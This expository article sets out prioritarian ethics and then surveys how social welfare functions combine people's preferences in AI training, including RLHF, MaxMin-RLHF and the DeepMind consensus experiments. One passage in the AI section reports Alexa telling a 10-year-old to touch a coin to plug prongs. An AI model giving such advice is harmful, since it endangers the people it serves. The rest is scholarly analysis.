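Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that Mill, Sidgwick and Hare argued for utilitarianism but assumed that well-being should be summed across people. Harsanyi derived this from premises that don't mention sums, so a prioritarian has to reject at least one of those premises.

Prioritarians can reply that other views face the same conflict between State Dominance and Ex Ante Pareto. The conflict requires only the judgement that (50, 50) is better than (80, 20), so it arises for every ranking that satisfies Pigou-Dalton, including leximin and the rank-weighted rules. Egalitarians who accept Pigou-Dalton therefore cannot use the conflict against prioritarians, but utilitarians still can, and will take it as a reason to reject Pigou-Dalton.

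Another reply is to reject the premise about expected well-being. Perhaps a chance of losing 30 units is worse for Carlie than an equal chance of gaining 30 is good for her. If the value of a risky option to a person is the expected square root of her well-being, the toss is worth only as much to Carlie, and to Dave, as 45 for certain. Both are then better off with 46, so the conflict disappears. The ex post rule now satisfies all four conditions, while the utilitarian sum violates Ex Ante Pareto. With this changed premise, Harsanyi's theorem becomes an argument for prioritarianism.

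This reply works only if the curve that describes what is good for an individual under risk is the same as g. If the curves differ, the ex post rule and the utilitarian rule both violate Ex Ante Pareto. The reply also revives the worry about relabelling, since a prioritarian who answers Harsanyi in this way gives the same rankings as a utilitarian who measures well-being by gambles. In *The Priority View*, McCarthy cites evidence that this measure differs from one based on direct comparisons when well-being is understood as preference satisfaction.

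In *Another Defence of the Priority View*, Parfit (2012) rejects Ex Ante Pareto itself. Suppose one of two strangers, Tom and Ted, is at 10 and the other is at 80, and we do not know which is which. We can raise the worse-off man to 20 or the better-off man to 91. Helping the better-off man gives each of them an expected level of 50.5, against 50 if we help the worse-off man, so Ex Ante Pareto favours it. But we also know that this choice will be worse for whichever man is badly off. If we knew his name, a prioritarian would tell us to help him, and Parfit sees no reason why not knowing it should matter.

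Parfit adds that the principle is biased towards utilitarian conclusions because it is based only on what would be prudent for each person. Harsanyi also argued that people with an equal chance of being anyone would choose the highest average well-being. Parfit thinks both arguments leave out the reasons that non-utilitarians care about, such as a stronger reason to help people who are worse off.

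Holtug judges whether a choice is right by its actual outcome. He denies that expected well-being is what ultimately matters, even to the individual, which removes the support for Ex Ante Pareto. He leaves the question of how to choose before the outcome is known to a separate decision procedure.

### One person, two possible futures

Parfit's argument about Tom and Ted relies on somebody being sure to lose. In *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009) argue against the priority view with a case in which only one person has anything at stake. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Anandi is equally likely to develop a severe or a slight impairment and needs treatment before anyone knows which.

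| Treatment | If severe | If slight | Expected well-being | Ex post score (square root) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the severe impairment | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 2.323 |
| For the slight impairment | 2 | 10 | 6 | 2.288 |

The ex post rule favours the treatment with the lower expected well-being. Nobody else gains from this, and Anandi has a good prudential reason to want the other treatment.

Suppose that Bernard will certainly have the severe impairment and Chimwala the slight one. We can raise Bernard from 2 to 4 or Chimwala from 7 to 10. Whatever g we choose, the ex post rule favours Bernard if and only if it favours treating Anandi for the severe impairment. Otsuka and Voorhoeve object that the cases differ, because Anandi's possible loss comes with a possible gain to her, whereas Bernard gets nothing from Chimwala's improvement. On their view, a rule that treats the cases alike fails to respect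 the separateness of persons.

The ex ante rule avoids the objection because it always follows expected well-being when only one person is affected. The equally distributed equivalent follows expected well-being if Anandi is the entire population, but adding even one unaffected person can change its ranking, as Ann's gamble shows.

Some prioritarians restrict the view to conflicts between people, so it does not apply to Anandi's case. This restriction is awkward because almost any treatment affects somebody else a little. If giving Anandi the better prospect means that a nurse loses one minute of rest, there is a conflict, and it would be strange if that were enough to restore the full extra weight on Anandi's worse future. Holtug instead defends the extra weight in one-person cases. He imagines a child, Friedrich, who will receive the same benefit of 5 units whether his life goes badly or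 well, and finds it natural to say that the benefit matters more if his life goes badly.

Parfit accepts that the ex post verdict sounds odd, but thinks how odd it is depends on who is choosing. If a patient is unconscious and the doctor does not know what he would want, the doctor may reasonably be more cautious than the patient would have to be for himself. If the patient is awake and asks for the riskier treatment, respect for his autonomy can be reason enough to give it, even if the cautious treatment would make the outcome better in expectation. *Prioritarianism*, a defence of pluralist versions of the view, likewise uses autonomy to explain the difference between Anandi's case and Bernard's. It argues that Otsuka and Voorhoeve can rule out this explanation only by assuming that we know nothing about the patient's own attitudes, which commits them to the controversial claim that welfare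 consists in an objective list of goods.

Parfit also has an argument that does not appeal to autonomy. If Ted is removed from the earlier case, so that Tom alone may be at 10 or 80, Tom's prospects stay the same. Otsuka agrees that when Ted is there, we should help whichever man is badly off. If we do not, and that man turns out to be Tom, we cannot justify our choice to him by saying that it gave him the better prospect. Parfit asks why the same justification should satisfy Tom when Ted is absent. Otsuka and Voorhoeve can reply that in that case no one has gained at Tom's expense, so the dispute is over whether a complaint like Tom's requires that someone has.

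Parfit concedes that people's prospects matter somewhat in themselves. If we can cure only one of two patients, Jack and Jill, and the one we cure will live to 80 while the other dies at 40, the ex post rule ranks choosing Jack outright and tossing a coin equally. Parfit thinks we should toss the coin, because choosing Jack outright would give Jill a much worse prospect than his. He therefore adds a principle that gives priority to people whose expected well-being is lower.

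The addition lets Parfit treat one-person and two-person gambles differently. Suppose Jack will live to 70 unless he takes an even gamble between 60 and 90, which would raise his life expectancy to 75. In a two-person version, Jack and Jill will both live to 70 unless we take a gamble that gives Jack an even chance of living to 60 or 70 and Jill an even chance of living to 70 or 90. Jack's expectancy falls to 65 and Jill's rises to 80. If we count an unaffected Jill at 70 in the first case, the combined expectancy is 145 in both, but in the second more of it goes to the person with the better prospect. Parfit can therefore accept the first gamble and reject the second. However, his view is no longer a single rule. Fleurbaey objects that a weighted mixture of an ex ante and an ex post criterion has the drawbacks of both, and Parfit says little about how much weight each part should get.

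### When the number of people varies

So far, we have assumed that the same people exist whatever we choose. If the number of people can change, a prioritarian sum can favour very large populations with very low well-being. Ten people at level 100 have a total well-being of 1,000 and a square-root score of 100. A population of 101 people at level 1 has a square-root score of 101, so it ranks higher even though its total well-being is only 101.

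Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion is the claim that, for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. The utilitarian sum implies this because enough small amounts of well-being add up to a larger total. Prioritarianism implies what Holtug calls the Super-repugnant Conclusion, that the larger population can be better even if its total well-being is smaller, because its units of well-being mostly fall at low levels, where they count for more.

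Within the isoelastic family, when γ is below 1, the population at level 1 outranks the ten people at level 100 once it exceeds 10 × 100^(1−γ). It needs 1,001 people under the utilitarian sum (γ = 0), 101 at γ = 0.5 and only 16 at γ = 0.9. Values of γ above 1 lead to a different absurdity, in which each additional person lowers the score however happy they are. At γ = 2, for example, g(w) is −1/w, which is negative at every positive level. Adding a constant to g doesn't change how populations of the same size are ranked, but it can change the ranking when sizes differ, because the constant counts once for each person. We therefore also have to decide at what level an extra life adds nothing to the score.

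Prioritarianism does better with lives that are not worth living. If g(w) = 1 − e^(−0.1w), a Kolm-Pollak function shifted to equal zero at zero, it takes 61 people at −1 to be worse than one person at −20. Under utilitarianism, it takes only 21. Adding someone at −10 lowers the score by 1.72, while adding someone at +10 raises it by only 0.63. Many people find this asymmetry attractive because they think avoiding the creation of miserable lives is more important than creating happy ones.

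A critical-level rule is meant to avoid the repugnant conclusions by subtracting g(l) for every person, where l is a positive level below which an extra life makes the outcome worse. With the square root and l = 4, the ten people at 100 score 80, while each person at level 1 scores −1, so no number of people at level 1 can outscore the ten. But 339 people at level 5 would, so the same problem arises for lives just above l. The rule also makes it worse to add three people at level 1, whose lives are worth living, than to add one person at zero, whose life is not.

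Averaging divides the prioritarian sum by the number of people. The ten then score 10 and the 101 score 1. This avoids the repugnant conclusions, but it makes the value of a new life depend on how well off everyone else is. A child at level 81 would lower the average if everyone else were at 100 and raise it if they were at 64, so Parfit's objection about the ancient Egyptians applies.

Parfit wanted to avoid these problems by restricting prioritarianism to choices in which the same people will exist whatever we do. For other choices, he wrote, "we need other principles". He was partly resisting the suggestion that we have prioritarian reasons to have children because people who never exist are badly off. One can reject that suggestion without accepting such a wide restriction, which excludes even the choice between having one child now and a different child two months later, as well as many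 long-term policies, since they affect who is born. O'Brien (2026), in *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Those Who Could Have Existed*, discusses a case of Otsuka's in which prioritarianism supports the intuitive ranking and egalitarianism seems unable to, but then questions the contrast.

Parfit's defence of the priority view does not keep to the restriction either. He argues that the view can explain something egalitarianism cannot by comparing a world where fifteen people each suffer a hundred years of agony with one where a billion people each suffer a minute of it. The agony totals about 1,500 years in the first world and 1,900 in the second, and neither contains inequality, yet the first is clearly worse. Prioritarianism explains why, but only if it applies to worlds with different numbers of people.

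## Using it to combine people's preferences for an AI system

A company that trains a chatbot has to work from people's reactions to its answers, whereas the committee in the city-planning example already knows how well off each resident would be. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment, in which an AI system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it takes into account the welfare of everyone it affects. They use social welfare functions as a benchmark for social alignment, though they consider the ideal unattainable in practice.

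### From ratings to one score

A prioritarian version of chatbot training would have four steps:

1. People rate an AI's outputs or say which of two they prefer.
2. Developers train a reward model for each person or group, which predicts how much that person or group would approve of an output.
3. A social welfare function combines the predicted scores.
4. The system picks the candidate output with the highest combined score, or developers train it further to produce outputs that score highly.

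The degree of priority, γ, enters only at step 3. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has no such step, because developers pool everyone's comparisons and train a single reward model. Pooling still combines people's preferences, but by a rule nobody chose. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best-fitting single model reproduces the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the data.

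That average can differ from the utilitarian sum. Reward models usually assume that a person prefers A to B with probability e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)), where r is the person's reward for each answer. Suppose 80 people have a reward for A that is 1 higher than for B, and 20 people have a reward for B that is 6 higher than for A. The sum favours B, by 120 to 80. But the 80 choose A 73 per cent of the time and the 20 almost never do, so A wins 59 per cent of the pooled comparisons, and a model trained on them ranks A higher. Strong preferences lose most of their weight because a person can choose B at most 100 per cent of the time, however much they prefer it.

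In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove that pooled training has the same expected effect on everyone as picking a random labeler for each question and following that person's choice. The proof assumes that each person's utility is a linear function of an output's features and that the training questions resemble those the system will later face.

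### The textbook's proposals

Hendrycks's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, suggests broader uses for social welfare functions than combining ratings. It suggests that AI could estimate how well off people would be under different policies, that developers could tie a system's rewards to social well-being even when the system has another goal, such as profit, and that an advanced AI could have a social welfare function as its objective.

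In one of the textbook's examples, a real incident, Amazon's Alexa told a 10-year-old girl to touch a coin to the exposed prongs of a half-inserted plug. The textbook describes a hypothetical well-being function that scores this act at −6, and an "artificial conscience", a separate model that penalises actions with very low scores. The isoelastic formula works only with positive numbers, so anyone combining these proposals would first have to choose a new zero point for the well-being scale.

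The textbook acknowledges that AI systems cannot yet estimate individual well-being reliably enough, and that someone must choose a theory of well-being and a degree of priority. A system might also raise the measured score without making anyone better off. Another problem is the "grouch", who always reports low well-being, whatever his circumstances. Under maximin, the system may end up catering to him indefinitely. At γ = 1, a grouch who reports 1 gets eight times the weight of someone who reports 8, but large enough gains to others can still outweigh his. Under the utilitarian sum, the low level of his scores has no effect, because only the differences between them matter.

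### DeepMind's consensus statements

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment that used the isoelastic function. In 746 groups, 3,211 people in Britain wrote opinions on questions such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, drafted 16 candidate consensus statements from each group's opinions. A reward model predicted, from each person's opinion, how much that person would agree with each candidate. The isoelastic function combined these predictions into a score for each candidate, and the group rated the highest-scoring statement on a seven-point scale.

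The main tests used the utilitarian version. Participants preferred its statements to those of the same model without fine-tuning more than 70 per cent of the time. They also preferred their favourite model statement to their favourite opinion from another group member 65 per cent of the time. The utilitarian version's advantage over the fine-tuned model without reranking was smaller but statistically reliable.

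A further test, reported in an appendix, compared the mean (utilitarian, γ = 0), the product (γ = 1) and the minimum (maximin). If γ worked as intended, the statements chosen for their minimum would have the highest minimum agreement, and likewise for the other two. None of the three showed this advantage. In the only comparison that differed clearly from chance, the utilitarian choice had higher minimum agreement than the maximin choice, the opposite of what was expected. Bakker and colleagues suggest that the utilitarian version already raised agreement among dissenters, which left little for the other functions to add.

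This doesn't show that the functions are interchangeable. They can select different candidates only if some candidates suit the average member and others suit the strongest dissenter, but all 16 candidates came from one model given the same opinions. Prediction errors may also have contributed. Maximin depends on the lowest predicted score, so a mistake about one person can decide the outcome, while mistakes partly cancel out in a mean. The experiment does show that a higher γ doesn't guarantee better treatment for the person it is meant to help.

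### Training for the lowest-scoring group

MaxMin-RLHF applies maximin during training. It first groups people by repeatedly assigning each person to the reward model that best explains their comparisons and refitting each model to the people assigned to it. It then repeatedly finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the language model to raise that reward.

Chakraborty and colleagues first measured how well a single pooled reward model predicted the choices of two groups, using GPT-4 to simulate the annotators.

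| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

At 2:1 the pooled model already predicts the minority's choices slightly worse than a coin toss. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model and had GPT-4 compare its answers with the starting model's on 50 prompts. After pooled training at 10:1, the trained model won 55 per cent of comparisons by the majority's standards and 45 per cent by the minority's. After maximin training, it won 57.5 per cent by the majority's standards and 60 per cent by the minority's.

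The majority lost nothing here, so the result does not test the main objection to maximin, which is that it gives absolute priority to the worst off. The same is true of a smaller experiment in which 80 per cent of the data favoured positive film reviews and 20 per cent favoured short ones, since a review can be both. The comparison was also only with pooled models, so some or all of the improvement may come from having separate reward models, which a utilitarian could use too.

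Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities. They found that MaxMin-RLHF served the minority poorly unless the minority supplied about 20 per cent of the data. MaxMin-RLHF learns each group's reward model from that group's comparisons alone, so its model of a small group is the least accurate. Their alternative uses the whole dataset to learn features that all groups share, and uses each group's own data only to decide how to weight them. They report win rates up to 20 per cent better than MaxMin-RLHF's. The aim is still maximin, and the improvement comes from better estimates of what the worst-off group wants.

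Wojtowicz and colleagues protect the worst off by maximising a weighted utilitarian sum under the constraint that nobody's welfare falls below a chosen floor. This is mathematically equivalent to giving people who would otherwise fall below the floor as much extra weight as it takes to prevent that. Someone just above the floor gets no extra weight, whereas a prioritarian function has no such jump in weight. If the designer sets the floor at the highest level everyone can reach simultaneously, the method becomes maximin, with the weighted sum used to choose between the options that remain.

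A test of the method used 2,387 people's preferences over chatbot answers. Under both the utilitarian optimum and pooled training, some people did worse than if the system had chosen between answers at random. Floors removed the worst losses but lowered average welfare, mostly because of the protection given to a small number of people. Whether that protection is worthwhile depends on how much those people would lose without it. A prioritarian sum takes the size of that loss into account, whereas a floor does not.

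### Between the sum and maximin

Some work uses intermediate values of γ, but most of it combines something other than different people's ratings. *GTAlign* (2025) trains a chatbot on the square root of the product of the user's welfare and the model's own, which ranks outcomes the same way as γ = 1. *Projection Optimization* (2025) combines rewards using an adjustable parameter, with max-min training at one extreme. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) recommends building the product rule or an egalitarian objective into reward models.

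Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, apply the isoelastic function across users. Their AI assistant can ask about a user's tastes or guess them, and its guesses are more often right for people with common tastes. They tested it on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, counting each person's top two as liked. A user's score starts at 10 and loses 1 for each wrong guess and 0.3 for each question. The best number of questions was four when γ was low, nine at γ = 5 and ten at γ = 10.

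As in the health surveys, those values of γ are less extreme than they look. At γ = 5, after four questions, a user with three wrong guesses gets only about eight times the weight of a user with none. A higher γ does not always call for more questions. In the theoretical version, a question counts against a user as much as a wrong guess, so asking about everything leaves every user at zero, and the best number of questions can rise with γ and then fall back to none.

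### A scale without a zero

In Park's model, users' scores have a zero by assumption. Rewards learned from comparisons have no fixed zero, because the formula for choice probabilities uses only the difference between rewards. Adding 5 to all of one person's rewards therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Suppose Maya's and Noor's rewards are (6, 1) for statement A and (3, 3) for statement B. The product and maximin rules both favour B. If we add 5 to Noor's rewards, the pairs become (6, 6) and (3, 8), and both rules favour A, even though Noor's comparisons fit both sets of numbers equally well. The utilitarian sum favours A in both cases.

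This is worse than the zero-point problem in the planning example, where the same shift applied to everybody. Here each person's scale can shift separately, so the data do not determine who is worst off. Even maximin, which gives the same answer wherever a common zero is set, can give different answers depending on these separate shifts. Bakker's participants gave ratings on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, but the researchers converted them into pairwise comparisons to train the reward model. They say they assume "for simplicity" that scores are comparable between people.

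Other papers fill the gap by convention. Wojtowicz and colleagues set each person's zero at what they would get from a random choice. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) combines the returns of several artificial agents, adding a constant to keep every number positive. The larger the constant, the less priority the worse-off agents get.

A unit of reward also may not mean the same thing for different people, which is a problem for the utilitarian sum too. In these models, the more consistently a person chooses between two options, the larger the gap between their rewards. Someone who clicks carelessly therefore gets small gaps and little influence, however much the answers matter to them. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) gives every stakeholder's preferences the same overall strength before averaging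 them. This keeps careless respondents from losing influence, but it also removes real differences in how much people care.

### Disagreement and disadvantage

Even a perfect scale of agreement would not measure well-being. If a group discusses taxes on the rich, the member who most dislikes the draft statement may be the richest. Maximin would require revising the statement in that member's favour, and would give no priority to a poor member who finds most drafts acceptable. In MaxMin-RLHF's film-review experiment, the minority are people who like short reviews, and there is no indication that they are badly off.

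Parfit's reason for giving priority to the worse off concerns how well people's lives go, so it does not support giving extra weight to low approval. There may be other reasons to do so, for example that a consensus statement should be one nobody strongly rejects. These reasons concern fair procedure or legitimacy and need their own defence.

A more faithful use of prioritarianism would weight each person's gain by how well off they are in life overall. A single chatbot answer changes a life very little, so each person's weight stays almost constant across the possible answers. With γ = 1, someone whose well-being is 40 would get twice the weight of someone at 80, regardless of what either thought of the answer. Answers would then be compared by a weighted sum of gains, so it wouldn't matter that the reward scale has no zero. Developers would still need comparable units and information about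 how well off each person is, which the rating methods above don't use.

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) recruited 2,508 people for five online studies of a tree-harvesting game. Some positions in the game were much more productive than others, and the harvest determined a bonus. Participants chose whether an AI assistant should help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible. Some knew their own position, while others chose behind a "veil of ignorance", Rawls's device for making people choose principles without knowing how they will fare.

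The odds of choosing to help the worst off were 9.3 times as high behind the veil in the first study, and between 2.2 and 4.5 times as high in the next three. Except in the last two studies, people who chose behind the veil were also more likely to stick to their choice later when it went against their interests. References to fairness predicted choices much better than attitudes to risk did, which counts against the idea that people were simply insuring themselves.

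The fifth study replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" and found no significant effect of the veil on choices. Participants could still see bar charts of the harvests, so the effect seems to depend on wording, much as it did in the Finnish income survey. Weidinger and colleagues call the option of helping the worst off prioritarian, but they define it as maximising the minimum. Because participants had only two options, their choices cannot distinguish maximin from prioritarianism with a moderate γ. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing hybrid principles.

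### Rewards for misreporting

The grouch is sincere, but other people might imitate him. Suppose Ann would score options A and B at 9 and 6, and Ben would score them at 6 and 8. The product rule favours A, by 54 to 48. If Ben takes 4 off both his scores, B wins by 24 to 18. He has still reported truthfully which option he prefers and by how much, so checking his comparisons would not reveal the change.

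This trick doesn't work on the utilitarian sum, but exaggeration can. For example, if Ben reports 5 and 9, B wins by 15 to 14. Both kinds of misreporting can work on prioritarian rules.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defends against manipulation by estimating each labeler's preferences separately and taking the median on each dimension, so that one extreme report has little influence and honesty is approximately the best policy. But a median conflicts with priority for the worst off, because it discounts the extreme scores to which a prioritarian function gives the most weight. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that pooled training also resists manipulation in the limiting case where labelers always choose their preferred answer. It then only counts votes on each question, so labelers gain nothing by pretending to care more.

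### Adding scores or counting votes

Several AI papers cite Harsanyi's theorem as a reason to add people's utilities. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses it to define the target of a reward model for users who disagree, and Wojtowicz and colleagues use it to justify weighted sums. The theorem applies to utilities that represent people's preferences between gambles. Rewards inferred from how consistently someone chooses between two texts may not be utilities of that kind, so the theorem does not by itself justify adding them.

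*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that preferences do not capture the full content of people's values and that, contrary to Harsanyi's assumption, a rational person need not maximise expected utility. It proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected negotiate those standards. Because the objection is to the preference scores themselves, it applies equally to a prioritarian who applies g to them.

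Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, look to social choice theory, which studies how to turn individual preferences into collective decisions. Many of its methods need only rankings. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes one that chooses an answer by lottery, with probabilities set so that the lottery does at least as well on average as any single answer in head-to-head votes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says such methods make the aggregation rule more explicit, but that some of the links to social choice theory are not yet settled practice.

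Voting rules don't need a zero point or a common unit for measuring well-being, but they cannot give people priority for being badly off. If 80 people mildly prefer A, 20 strongly prefer B, and everyone always votes for their favourite, A wins every vote, even if the 20 are the worst-off people in the population.
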